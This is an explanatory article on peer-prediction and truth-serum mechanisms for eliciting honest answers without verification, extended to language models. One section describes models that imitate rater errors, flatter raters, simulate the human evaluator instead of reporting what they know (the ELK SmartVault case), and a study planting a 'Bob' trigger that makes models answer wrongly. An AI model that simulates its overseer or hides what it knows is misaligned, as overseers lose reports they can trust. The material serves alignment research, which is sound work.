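# Eliciting truth without verification: peer-prediction mechanisms, language models and salient false signals

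## Asking for the truth when nobody can check the answer

Information elicitation without verification is the problem of getting honest answers from people when the asker cannot check them. Economists and computer scientists have studied it since the early 2000s, mainly by designing payment rules. The best-known family of rules, called peer prediction, pays each person according to how their answer relates statistically to other people's answers, without using an answer key. More recently, AI researchers have applied the idea to language models, which may contain information that no human supervisor can confirm. Both uses depend on truth being what separate informants have in common, and both run into difficulty when the informants share something else more strongly.

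### Graders, reviewers and their pay

When a class is too large for teachers to mark every essay, students can grade one another. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, built their analysis around this case. Careful reading takes time, and a student who skims an essay can give it a plausible mark that looks just like one from a student who read it. Reviews of restaurants and films have the same weakness. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, surveyed more than 25 payment schemes and listed cases where checking is impossible, such as when a drug-trial participant describes her own side effects or a forecaster makes a prediction that can't be checked until everyone involved has died.

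A respondent's signal is her private information about the question, which may be noisy or misleading. Her report is what she tells the person running the scheme. For a student grader, the signal is her impression of the work's quality from reading it, and the report is the mark she enters. The designer of the scheme sees only the reports.

If the truth comes out later, the designer has a good tool. A proper scoring rule is a way of paying for a probability forecast under which stating one's real probability maximises expected pay. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. Someone who believes that an event has an 80% chance, and who announces the probability q, expects to receive

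0.8 · log q + 0.2 · log(1 − q).

This expression is highest at q = 0.8. With natural logarithms, the honest forecast has an expected score of −0.50, against −0.64 for an exaggerated 95% and −0.69 for a noncommittal 50%. The scores are negative, so in practice a designer adds a constant. The honest forecast is the best choice whatever anyone else does, provided the forecaster cares about her average pay and not its riskiness. Lehmann advises using such rules wherever the truth is available. Even a small chance of a later check is enough in principle, because multiplying every payment by the same probability does not change the best forecast.

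Without the truth, the designer has to compare each answer with another respondent's, which turns a solitary task into a game. The simplest version pays people for giving the same answer. In an early computer game, two players labelled the same image and scored when their words matched. Paying for agreement can discourage people from reporting what only they know. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture, but doubts that her partner will, does better to type "lynx".

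Peer-prediction schemes try to repair this with more carefully designed payments. Most of them assume a common prior, meaning that all respondents start with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is and how signals relate to the truth and to one another. A respondent can then use her own signal to infer what her neighbour has probably seen. The solution concept is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each respondent, in which nobody can raise her expected pay by changing only her own strategy. A strategy is a rule that turns signals into reports. Everyone reports their signal honestly in a truthful equilibrium, while the reports in an uninformative equilibrium carry no information about the question.

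Gao and colleagues explain that peer prediction always has uninformative equilibria. If the other students all give marks that don't depend on the essay, a student has no reason to base hers on it either. In much of the later theory, researchers have therefore tried to make the truthful equilibrium Pareto dominant, meaning that it pays every respondent at least as much as any other equilibrium.

Even this does not determine which equilibrium people will play. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often converge on an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win if the numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, and all of those are equally good, yet people tend to choose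 1, 50 or 100. In a grading scheme, a focal point could be a mark that everyone regards as normal.

How well the schemes work on real people is uncertain. Lehmann judges the evidence sparse and generally weak, and blames much of this on complexity, because a respondent who cannot see how her report affects her payment has little reason to respond to the incentive.

### One signal and one cue

Suppose an essay is equally likely to be good or bad. Each respondent's signal about its quality is right 80% of the time, and respondents err independently. Two honest respondents then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Everyone also sees a cue unrelated to quality, such as whether the essay is in a serif typeface. The cue is present half the time, and everyone reads it without error.

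Suppose a respondent earns one unit for matching a randomly chosen peer. If the others are honest, she earns 0.68 on average by being honest, 0.5 by always saying "good", and 0.32 by reporting the opposite of her signal, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. But if the others say "good" whenever the cue is present and "bad" otherwise, she earns a full unit by following the cue and only 0.5 by being honest. Following the cue is therefore also an equilibrium, as is everyone always saying "good", and both pay everyone more than honest reporting does.

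The designer, by contrast, is better off with honest respondents. A majority vote among three of them is right 89.6% of the time, compared with half of the time for three cue-followers.

Mutual information states the difference in general terms. It measures how much knowing one variable tells about another, and it is zero when the two are independent:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

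With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is the most that two yes-or-no variables can share.

| What everyone reports | Chance that two respondents agree | Information about a peer's report | Information about the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their honest signal | 68% | 0.10 bits | 0.28 bits |
| The irrelevant cue | 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always "good" | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

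Paying for mutual information instead of agreement removes the reward for always saying "good", but it makes the cue look about ten times as valuable as the honest signal. Gao and colleagues modelled this situation with two signals: a high-quality one that takes effort to obtain, and a low-quality one that takes none, is irrelevant and is the same for everyone. They proved that no general-purpose scheme that uses only the reports can guarantee that truth-telling is Pareto dominant.

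### Models that know more than their overseers

With student graders the problem is mostly effort, since a teacher with enough time could check any mark, but with language models the limit is human ability. Developers train models partly on human labels and ratings, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) points to two known results: models imitate human mistakes, and they produce false claims that human raters like. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its laser-ranging data to a human operator. The drone's software uses the data to judge the size and distance of objects, but the operator cannot interpret them, despite having every data point that the drone has.

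Latent knowledge is information that a model has internally, whether or not its answers state it. The standard account of how to elicit it is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an imaginary automated building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. A model called the predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans judge the predicted footage, and a search procedure chooses actions whose footage looks good. Most action sequences are too complicated for a human to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, and its predicted footage would look perfect. Yet to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation.

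So the developers add a second output to the model, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on cases simple enough for humans to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct reporter (which they call the "direct translator") translates the predictor's picture of events into human terms. The human simulator works out what a human would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as the answer. In the training cases the human belief is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when tampering deceives the human, which is when the answer matters. ARC's *ELK prize results* illustrate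 the contrast with two worlds that have identical camera footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it. The human simulator gives the same answers in both.

Training on harder cases does not ensure that a reporter's answers are true. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool an onlooker, then using the operator's labels, because the operator knows what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of, and the operator exploits one that an ordinary onlooker may miss. A reporter that simulates an onlooker who checks all hundred would still match every label, but it would fail on tampering beyond human understanding. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

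Labelling mistakes make things worse, especially when they are systematic. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, so a network may not learn scattered errors in its feedback. But if raters regularly favour answers that agree with them, "agree with the rater" is a simple rule that fits much of the data, and the network is likely to learn it.

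Friedl and colleagues turned the argument into theorems. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, then every agent that performs optimally under all changes of circumstance simulates the evaluator and is dishonest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favour any of several equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. The second theorem shows that this is possible but not how likely it is. It also covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it does not rule out methods that look inside the model. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) tried such a method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then fitted probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's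 internal activations. The probes usually recovered the right answer even when the output was wrong. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and errors that arise in ordinary training could be represented differently in the network.

### Where the game and the model part company

The vocabulary of peer prediction carries over to models roughly as follows.

| Game-theoretic term | With people | With models |
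|---|---|---|
| Respondent | A student or reviewer | A model, a copy of it, a prompt or a probe |
| Signal | An impression from reading | The model's own best answer, or a pattern in its activations |
| Report | A mark | An answer, a label or a probe's output |
| Pay | Money or course credit | A score, a training loss or a reward |
| Equilibrium | Nobody gains by changing alone | A point where training could settle |

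Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, follow the original game closely. They treat each model's private answer as its signal, score a model by how much its answer helps another model predict a third one's, and use the scores as a training reward. The analogy is weaker for other methods. Contrast-consistent search, for instance, fits a probe by minimizing a loss function so that a statement and its negation receive opposite answers, and the probe has no interests that an incentive could appeal to.

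Mechanism design and language-model training differ most in what rewards are for. Mechanism design takes people's wishes as given and arranges the situation so that honesty serves those wishes. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. People bid what the object is worth to them because the winner actually receives it. A language model in everyday use receives no reward for an honest reply, so training has to produce a disposition to honesty that lasts after the rewards stop. No equilibrium theorem shows that it will.

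*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies how two learners who answer a series of yes-or-no tasks for pay might arrive at an equilibrium. It shows that honesty is not guaranteed by "no regret", a standard requirement that a learner end up doing about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. Two no-regret learners can follow a prearranged sequence of answers and ignore their signals. The paper also analyses a popular scheme that rewards agreement on the same task and penalises agreement across different tasks. Under this scheme and a further condition, learners who choose strategies by accumulated reward converge either to both telling the truth or to both reporting its exact opposite. The reports alone are not enough to distinguish these two outcomes. Knowing which answer is more common would distinguish them, but not in the example above, where good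 and bad items are equally common.

The idea of deviating alone also fits models badly. Copies of one model share their weights, so a single training update can move all of them to the cue together, a joint move that no single student could bring about. Copies also don't err independently. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinate substantially better than mixed groups because their outputs vary less, which is a reason for caution in treating their agreement as evidence. Qiu and colleagues themselves call the common prior unrealistic for models with different training data, and they offer a weaker guarantee for large and varied groups.

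### What makes a false signal salient

A salient confound is something, other than the truth, that respondents share more strongly or read more easily than the truth. "Salient" covers four properties here, and a confound can have one without the others.

The shared cue may be less noisy than quality. Respondents read the typeface identically but disagree about quality on 32% of essays. Or the cue may take less effort to observe, like the length of an essay, which is visible at a glance. In the example, when the others are honest, reading the essay is worth 0.18 more than guessing, so a student will not read if the effort outweighs that gain, even when no shared cue exists.

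A confound may also be easier to coordinate on. Players in a coordination game can settle on the number 50 because each expects the others to think of it, even though it isn't a precise or easily obtained signal of anything. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on such games and found that they often matched or outperformed humans, but did poorly where the obvious choice depended on subtle cultural knowledge. A group of models may have different focal points from the people supervising them.

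Finally, a feature may be more prominent in a model's activations, which requires only one model. Canavan and colleagues applied several elicitation methods to political statements that had both a factual rating and a party leaning. Most of the methods separated the statements by leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The prominent feature need not be one that a person would notice or coordinate on. In some of their experiments with mathematics problems, the distracting feature was extra punctuation.

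### Three ways to fail

Elicitation can fail because respondents settle on the wrong equilibrium. Honest reporting is also stable, but they follow the cue because it pays 1 instead of 0.68, because it is easier, or because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. This is a failure of incentives, which a designer can fix if they can make honesty pay more than the alternatives.

A different failure occurs when the scheme doesn't specify which signal the designer wants. A respondent who reports the typeface is reporting a genuine signal. If "serif" and "sans serif" replace "good" and "bad", a rule based only on the pattern of reports gives the same payments. Raising the reward for well-correlated reports also raises the reward for reporting the typeface. The SmartVault has a similar gap, since the training data fit the human simulator and the direct reporter equally well. Closing the gap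 takes information from outside the reports, such as a spot check, which compares a randomly chosen report with a trusted evaluation.

Respondents may also honestly report an error that they share. Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is stating what one believes most likely, from truthfulness, which is stating what is true. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy and faithfully passes on a wrong call. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers are true when its observations settle the question, but the referee's observations do not settle it. If the errors of the graders in the example are independent, two graders who agree are right 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If they all learned to judge essays from the same flawed handbook and so always receive identical signals, they agree on every essay but are still right only 80%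 of the time. A better payment for honesty cannot help, because they are all honest already.

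## The original peer-prediction game and its unwanted equilibria

### Why matching answers is not enough

Output-agreement schemes pay people for matching one another. Waggoner and Chen (2013) analysed the whole family in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*. Their leading example is the ESP Game, an image-labelling game that has produced labels for more than a hundred million images. The designer needs no knowledge of the players. She compares two answers by some measure of distance and pays more the closer they are.

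Waggoner and Chen proved that output agreement elicits the correct answer according to the players' common knowledge, meaning what they all know, all know that the others know, and so on. This can be much less than their combined knowledge. Suppose one of three things is true, and Ann can tell only whether it is the first, while Bob can tell only whether it is the third. Together they have enough information to identify the true one, but nothing that either has learned is common knowledge.

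Paying for agreement also discourages unusual reports, as with the lynx. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) quantified this problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, the paper that gave peer prediction its name. In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. After a bad experience, a buyer thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one, so she expects to match that buyer 54% of the time if she lies and 46% of the time if she is honest.

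### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues solve this by treating each report as a forecast of someone else's report. For every possible signal, the designer calculates how likely a peer is to report each answer, so respondents never have to state or calculate a probability themselves. When a respondent reports a signal, the designer uses a proper scoring rule to score the matching forecast against a peer's actual report. A buyer who reports a bad experience gets the score for forecasting a 54% chance that her peer reports a good one. If she reports a good experience, the forecast is 71%.

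With the logarithmic rule, a buyer who had a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she claims a good one. Lying makes her report more likely to match her peer's, but it commits her to a forecast she believes is too confident.

The general proof is short. Write g(r | s) for the probability that an honest peer reports r when the respondent's own signal is s. If she reports a, her expected pay is

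Σ g(r | s) · log g(r | a),

where the sum runs over the peer's possible reports. Subtracting what she would expect from honesty leaves

Σ g(r | s) · log [ g(r | a) / g(r | s) ] ≤ Σ g(r | s) · [ g(r | a) / g(r | s) − 1 ] = 0.

The inequality holds because log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. Lying therefore earns strictly less than honesty unless both signals lead to the same forecast, which Miller and colleagues show happens only by coincidence. The result holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, but only if the peer is honest and the designer knows the prior. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings.

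In the running example of the essays, a grader's signal is right 80% of the time and two honest graders agree 68% of the time. The logarithmic rule then gives these expected payments:

| What the peers do | What the respondent does | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | Reports honestly | −0.63 |
| Report honestly | Always says "good" | −0.76 |
| Report honestly | Reports the opposite of her signal | −0.90 |
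| Always say "good" | Always says "good" | −0.39 |
| Follow the typeface | Follows the typeface | −0.39 |
| Report the opposite | Reports the opposite | −0.63 |

As under simple pay for agreement, honesty is an equilibrium, but not the best-paid one. Because good and bad essays are equally common, the designer forecasts a 68% chance of a match whichever answer the respondent gives. The respondent scores −0.39 for a match and −1.14 for a mismatch, which is output agreement on a different scale. The forecasts protect people with unusual signals when one answer is more common than the other, but they don't remove the uninformative equilibria.

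Raising the stakes doesn't help either. When the others are honest, reading the essay is worth about 0.14 more than always saying "good". If reading takes a dollar's worth of effort, the designer has to multiply the scores by at least 7.4 to make it worthwhile. Miller and colleagues prove that some such multiplier always exists. But the multiplier also raises the advantage of everyone saying "good" from 0.24 to about $1.78 per essay, and those graders also save the effort of reading.

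Miller and colleagues recognised that respondents might collude. With at least three respondents, the designer can subtract from each respondent's score the score of someone whose pay that respondent cannot influence. The payments then sum to zero, so the group as a whole cannot gain from collusion. In the running example, honest graders and those who always say "good" would all average zero, but the honest ones would be worse off because they spent time reading. Miller and colleagues also suggest choosing each respondent's peer at random after the reports are in, and hiring an outside expert to evaluate the product when the pattern of ratings looks suspicious.

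Another problem arises when a respondent knows something about her peers that the designer has not asked for. An economist on an interdisciplinary panel may have a sense of how computer scientists will rate a proposal. The designer forecasts their ratings from the economist's rating alone, so the economist may shade it to bring the forecast closer to what she expects. She would do the same with a cue that sways other graders' marks, even if she would prefer to ignore it. Miller and colleagues advise asking about enough separate aspects (food, décor and service for a restaurant, for example) that nothing left out helps to predict a peer's report, but the designer must think of the cue first.

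### Making honesty pay the most

In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) worked out every equilibrium of the 2005 mechanism for yes-or-no signals. There are between seven and nine, and in each, all respondents use the same strategy. The running example has all nine. Graders can report honestly, report the opposite, always say "good", always say "bad", answer at random, or use one of four partly random strategies. In one of these four, graders report every bad essay honestly but call about a quarter of the good ones bad.

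Following the typeface is not on the list, because respondents in this model see nothing except their own signals.

Kong and colleagues then changed the mechanism in two steps to make honesty pay strictly more than any other equilibrium. They first chose the scoring rule so that honesty pays more than every other equilibrium except the two in which everyone always gives the same answer. For some priors, the resulting rule pays nothing for a mismatch, 1 for agreement on the rarer answer, and less for agreement on the more common one.

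The second step penalizes a respondent whenever all the *other* respondents give the same report. Her own report cannot affect the penalty, so her best reply does not change and the equilibria stay the same. But if everyone always says "good", everyone is now penalized every time, whereas honest respondents in a large group will rarely be penalized because they will rarely be unanimous.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

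- There are only two possible signals.
- Respondents have a common prior, and the designer knows it.
- Receiving a signal makes a respondent think it more likely that others received it too.
- One signal is more common than the other.
- There are enough respondents that honest ones are seldom unanimous by chance.

The goal is impossible with two respondents. By the paper's calculation, at most 30 respondents are needed for an item that satisfies between 50% and 90% of people, if every rate in that range is equally likely.

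In the running example the fourth assumption fails, so no rule based on the reports can pay honest graders more than graders who all reverse their signals.

The typeface is a harder case because the outcome depends on how accurately graders read it. If everyone reads it perfectly, their reports are unanimous on every essay and they pay the penalty. If 30 graders each read it correctly 90% of the time, any one grader's 29 peers are unanimous on only about 5% of essays, yet any two graders still agree 82% of the time, more often than honest graders do. Whether following the typeface then pays better than honesty depends on the size of the penalty, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

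Kong and Schoenebeck's later paper, *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, removes the requirement that the designer know the prior. Their Disagreement Mechanism rewards people with the same information for agreeing and people with different information for disagreeing. Honest reporting earns strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except for some that amount to relabelling the answers.

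### What people did when researchers paid them this way

Kong and colleagues call an equilibrium "focal" if it pays the most, whereas Schelling's focal points are the options that people actually converge on. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether honesty is focal in Schelling's sense, with 1,988 players recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market.

In the game's Halloween story, a group of children visits one of two houses, each equally likely. One house gives out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet, then tells a clown which kind it was, truthfully or not. The clown pays each child according to all the claims. Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds, could not talk to one another, and saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each earned a dollar plus their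 average reward per round.

The researchers used payment rules of a type developed by Jurca and Faltings, who had generalised the 2005 mechanism to compare a report with several peers' reports at once. The researchers inferred strategies from the claims by fitting a statistical model in which each player follows one of four hidden strategies and occasionally switches. A simpler method of matching claims to strategies gave almost identical results.

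| Payment rule | Players per game | Expected pay for honesty | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended with everyone making the same claim | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on M&M's pays most | 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46%, on M&M's | About 5% |
| Both kinds of agreement pay the same | 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | 4 | $0.90 | $0.80 | Not an equilibrium | None |
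| Unanimity pays very little | 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The second rule is plain output agreement. Neither sweet paid more, but gummy bears were slightly more common overall, at 55%. Players said in the exit survey that they had noticed this and deliberately coordinated on gummy bears.

The fourth rule comes closest to testing the idea behind Kong and colleagues' penalty. It made the obvious uninformative equilibria unattractive by paying more than three times as much for honesty as for unanimity. Players avoided unanimity, but no game settled on honesty, and only 16% of players were honest throughout. Players earned $0.57 a round on average, more than the $0.50 they could have expected if everyone had been honest.

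In a fifth version, 411 workers played alone for a constant $0.90 a round. Two-thirds of them were honest in every round, although lying would not have reduced their pay. The researchers concluded that peer prediction may do harm where honesty is about as easy as strategic behaviour.

That conclusion fits the experiment better than it fits most uses of peer prediction. Players could see which sweet they had received without effort, but reading an essay takes work, and a flat payment gives a grader no reason to do it. Kong and colleagues add that nobody told the players about the truthful equilibrium, though a real surveyor would have good reason to. The players paid a constant amount also didn't see anyone else's claims, so the payment rule was not the only way they differed from the other players. Fixed groups playing 20 rounds also have more chance to coordinate than reviewers who never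 meet the same peers again.

Other studies have been more favourable. Gao, Mao and colleagues cite a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), which asked psychologists anonymously about their own questionable research practices. Respondents given incentives by the Bayesian truth serum, a related scheme, admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. The honest answer was embarrassing, so respondents had a reason to lie that the incentive could counteract. Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online polling platform and found that it could perform about as well. Neither study establishes that individuals were honest, since nobody could check the psychologists' admissions and a poll can perform well overall even if some participants misreport.

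### Answering one after another

In all these schemes, respondents answer at the same time or without seeing the reports that determine their pay. In a prediction market, traders act in sequence. Each trader sees the current forecast, changes it, and earns money if the change brings it closer to the eventual outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a version that never needs the outcome.

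Respondents arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and announce their own. After each announcement the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final forecast, r, then stands in for the truth. A respondent who moved the forecast from p to q receives

r · log(q / p) + (1 − r) · log[(1 − q) / (1 − p)].

The last few respondents receive a flat fee instead. In the essay example, the forecast that an essay is good starts at 50%. An honest grader who thinks it is good moves the forecast to 80%, and a second grader who agrees moves it to 94%. If the market closes at 99%, the first grader receives 0.46 and the second receives 0.15.

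Early respondents might try to mislead later ones. In an example from the paper, an early respondent believes the probability is 49% but could announce 99%, as if she had seen strong evidence. If the next person knows very little and sets the final forecast, it will also end near 99%. Under a simpler rule that scores only the early respondent's own forecast, she would earn −0.69 for honesty and −0.06 for lying.

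The solution is to put enough independently informed people between her and the end of the market that their evidence outweighs her false report. The influence she can have shrinks exponentially with their number. For graders who are right 80% of the time, the formula in the paper puts the number needed at six. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with enough such people, reporting honestly and believing that others do the same is an equilibrium. They assume a common prior and signals that are independent given the truth.

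The sequential game still has an uninformative equilibrium. If everyone expects all later respondents to announce 90% whatever they have seen, each does best to announce 90% as well. But a respondent who repeats the previous forecast receives zero, because q equals p. Only the first is paid, for moving the forecast from its starting point. Similarly, if respondents all rely on a shared cue, only the first to use it is paid, because the others have nothing to add. In the simultaneous game, by contrast, everyone who follows the typeface earns more than an honest grader.

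Honest respondents earn a positive amount on average, but the amount shrinks as the forecast settles. In the essay example, the first grader can expect about 0.19 and the second about 0.13. Reading an essay takes every grader the same effort, so at some point the expected pay no longer covers it, and repeating the previous forecast becomes the better choice. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the question of effort to future work.

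Using the final forecast as the benchmark also matters. If the designer instead scores each person against the person a fixed, even number of places later, respondents can alternate between announcing 0% and 100%. Each respondent then completely reverses the previous forecast and exactly matches her own benchmark. The paper proves that this is an equilibrium in which everyone receives an infinite payment.

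Independence is the assumption most likely to fail when respondents have learned from the same source. Suppose five graders share the flawed handbook but believe their signals are independent. Each honestly treats the earlier forecasts as independent evidence. After the fifth grader, the market forecast is 99.9%, though the handbook is right only 80% of the time.

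## The Bayesian truth serum and answers more common than predicted

### An answer and a forecast

The mechanism of Miller and colleagues works only if the designer knows the prior. A year before they published it, the MIT researcher Dražen Prelec described a method that avoids this requirement in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004). Each respondent gives her own answer and also forecasts how the others will answer. The forecasts provide the information that the designer would otherwise need in advance.

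The score has two parts. Suppose a respondent answers k. Write x(j) for the share of respondents who gave answer j, y(j) for her own forecast of that share, and g(j) for the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of it. She receives

log [ x(k) / g(k) ] + Σ x(j) · log [ y(j) / x(j) ].

The first term is the information score, which is positive when her answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted. The sum is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. Prelec allows the designer to weight the two parts differently. With equal weights, as here, the group's payments always add up to zero.

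Honest answers score well because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the essay example, a grader who thinks an essay is good expects 68% of the others to agree with her. She expects those graders to forecast 68% for "good" and the remaining 32% of graders to forecast only 32%. She therefore expects an average forecast of 56%, below the 68% she expects to answer "good", so she expects the group to underestimate how common "good" is. A grader who thinks the essay is bad reasons in the same way about "bad".

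If a large group of graders is honest, 80% judge the essay correctly. The correct answer then has an information score of 0.31 and the wrong one −0.62. Since each grader is 80% sure of her own signal, she expects a score of 0.13 for reporting it and −0.43 for reporting the opposite. A rare answer can also score well if the group expected it to be even rarer. This removes the incentive to give the broader answer "lynx" when the animal is an Iberian lynx.

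Prelec proved that honest answers and forecasts form an equilibrium, on these assumptions:

- Respondents have a common prior, although the designer need not know it.
- Their signals are independent given the true state of affairs, and people with the same signal draw the same conclusions.
- Different signals lead to different beliefs about the group.
- The group is large enough that one report barely changes the averages. How large depends on the prior.

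The Bayesian truth serum still has uninformative equilibria. Everyone receives zero if they all answer "good" and forecast 100% for it, or if they all grade by typeface and identify it without error. Honest graders also average zero once the designer adds the prediction score, so the effort of reading leaves them worse off than graders who don't read, as it does under Miller and colleagues' zero-sum payments.

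A cue that graders occasionally misread is more troublesome than one they all read correctly. If graders read the typeface correctly 90% of the time, following it earns an average information score of 0.15, compared with 0.13 for honest grading. Prelec showed that the average score in a large honest group measures how much one respondent's signal adds to what a peer's signal already reveals. A second reading of the typeface adds nothing if everyone reads it correctly, but it does add information if graders sometimes make errors.

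### Smaller groups and real respondents

With only three respondents, honesty may not be an equilibrium under Prelec's score, and a forecast of 0% or 100% can bring an unlimited penalty. Lehmann lists later versions that work with as few as three people, first for yes-or-no questions and then for questions with more possible answers.

The robust Bayesian truth serum is the version for yes-or-no questions. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each judge whether an essay is good. To score Ann's answer, the designer moves Bob's forecast towards it and uses a quadratic scoring rule to compare the result with Carol's report. If Ann thinks the essay is good, she believes that knowing her signal would lead Bob to raise his forecast, and answering "good" moves it in that direction. The designer also scores Ann's own forecast against Carol's report.

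Another variant, the peer truth serum, doesn't require forecasts. It pays respondents for matching a peer's answer, and pays more when that answer is rare in a public record of earlier answers. If 80% of earlier answers were "good" and 20% were "bad", matching on "bad" pays four times as much as matching on "good", before the designer subtracts a constant from every payment.

Experiments with people are hard to interpret because most experimenters did not explain the scoring. Prelec had suggested simply assuring respondents that honesty would maximise their reward. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it depends only on whether respondents believe the claim, not on the mechanism. The claim may also be false, since it holds only if other respondents are honest and the mechanism's assumptions are met.

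The method seems to work. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people donated 44% of their earnings when the money was real. People answering hypothetically said they would donate 77%, but those who also received the assurance said 47%. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect in votes on funding a public good. Support was 40% when the money was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical and voters received the assurance.

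One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments comes closer to testing the mechanism itself. Respondents said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. No one told them that honesty would score best, but they saw their scores after each answer, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. Lehmann also notes that respondents in public datasets often have very different priors. A designer could use the forecasts to check for this, but he found no study that reported doing so.

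### Picking the surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can also help find the truth, whether or not anyone is paid. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than respondents predict on average.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people in their survey said yes, probably because they knew it as a large historic city. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. The average forecast for "yes" was therefore higher than the actual vote, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. When asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the majority correctly said yes,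 and the rule also selected "yes".

The proof for two possible answers is simple. Let v be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and u the share who would vote for it if it were wrong. People are more likely to receive evidence for an answer when it is true, so v is greater than u. A respondent who gives the correct answer a probability b forecasts its vote share as

b · v + (1 − b) · u,

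which is less than v unless she is certain. The average forecast therefore underestimates the correct answer, even if most people vote for the wrong one.

Prelec and colleagues also proved that votes and confidence levels alone cannot always identify the truth. They constructed two simplified cases, modelled on the Philadelphia and Columbia questions, with ideal respondents:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
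|---|---|---|
| Actual "yes" vote | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of the "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

A method that looks only at votes and confidence must give the same answer to both questions, so it gets one of them wrong.

The researchers tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 items covering American state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of twentieth-century artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. In the studies that also asked for confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

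The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. In the general-knowledge study, the average forecast was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the items, which left the rule few chances to overturn a majority. The panels were also small, such as those of 25 dermatologists and 20 art professionals.

The art study shows how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. Most people know that expensive works are rare, so they guess low when they see an unfamiliar piece. A vote count includes that shared assumption once for each voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it cost more than $30,000, while the majority vote was right only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

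### One poll with two possible outcomes

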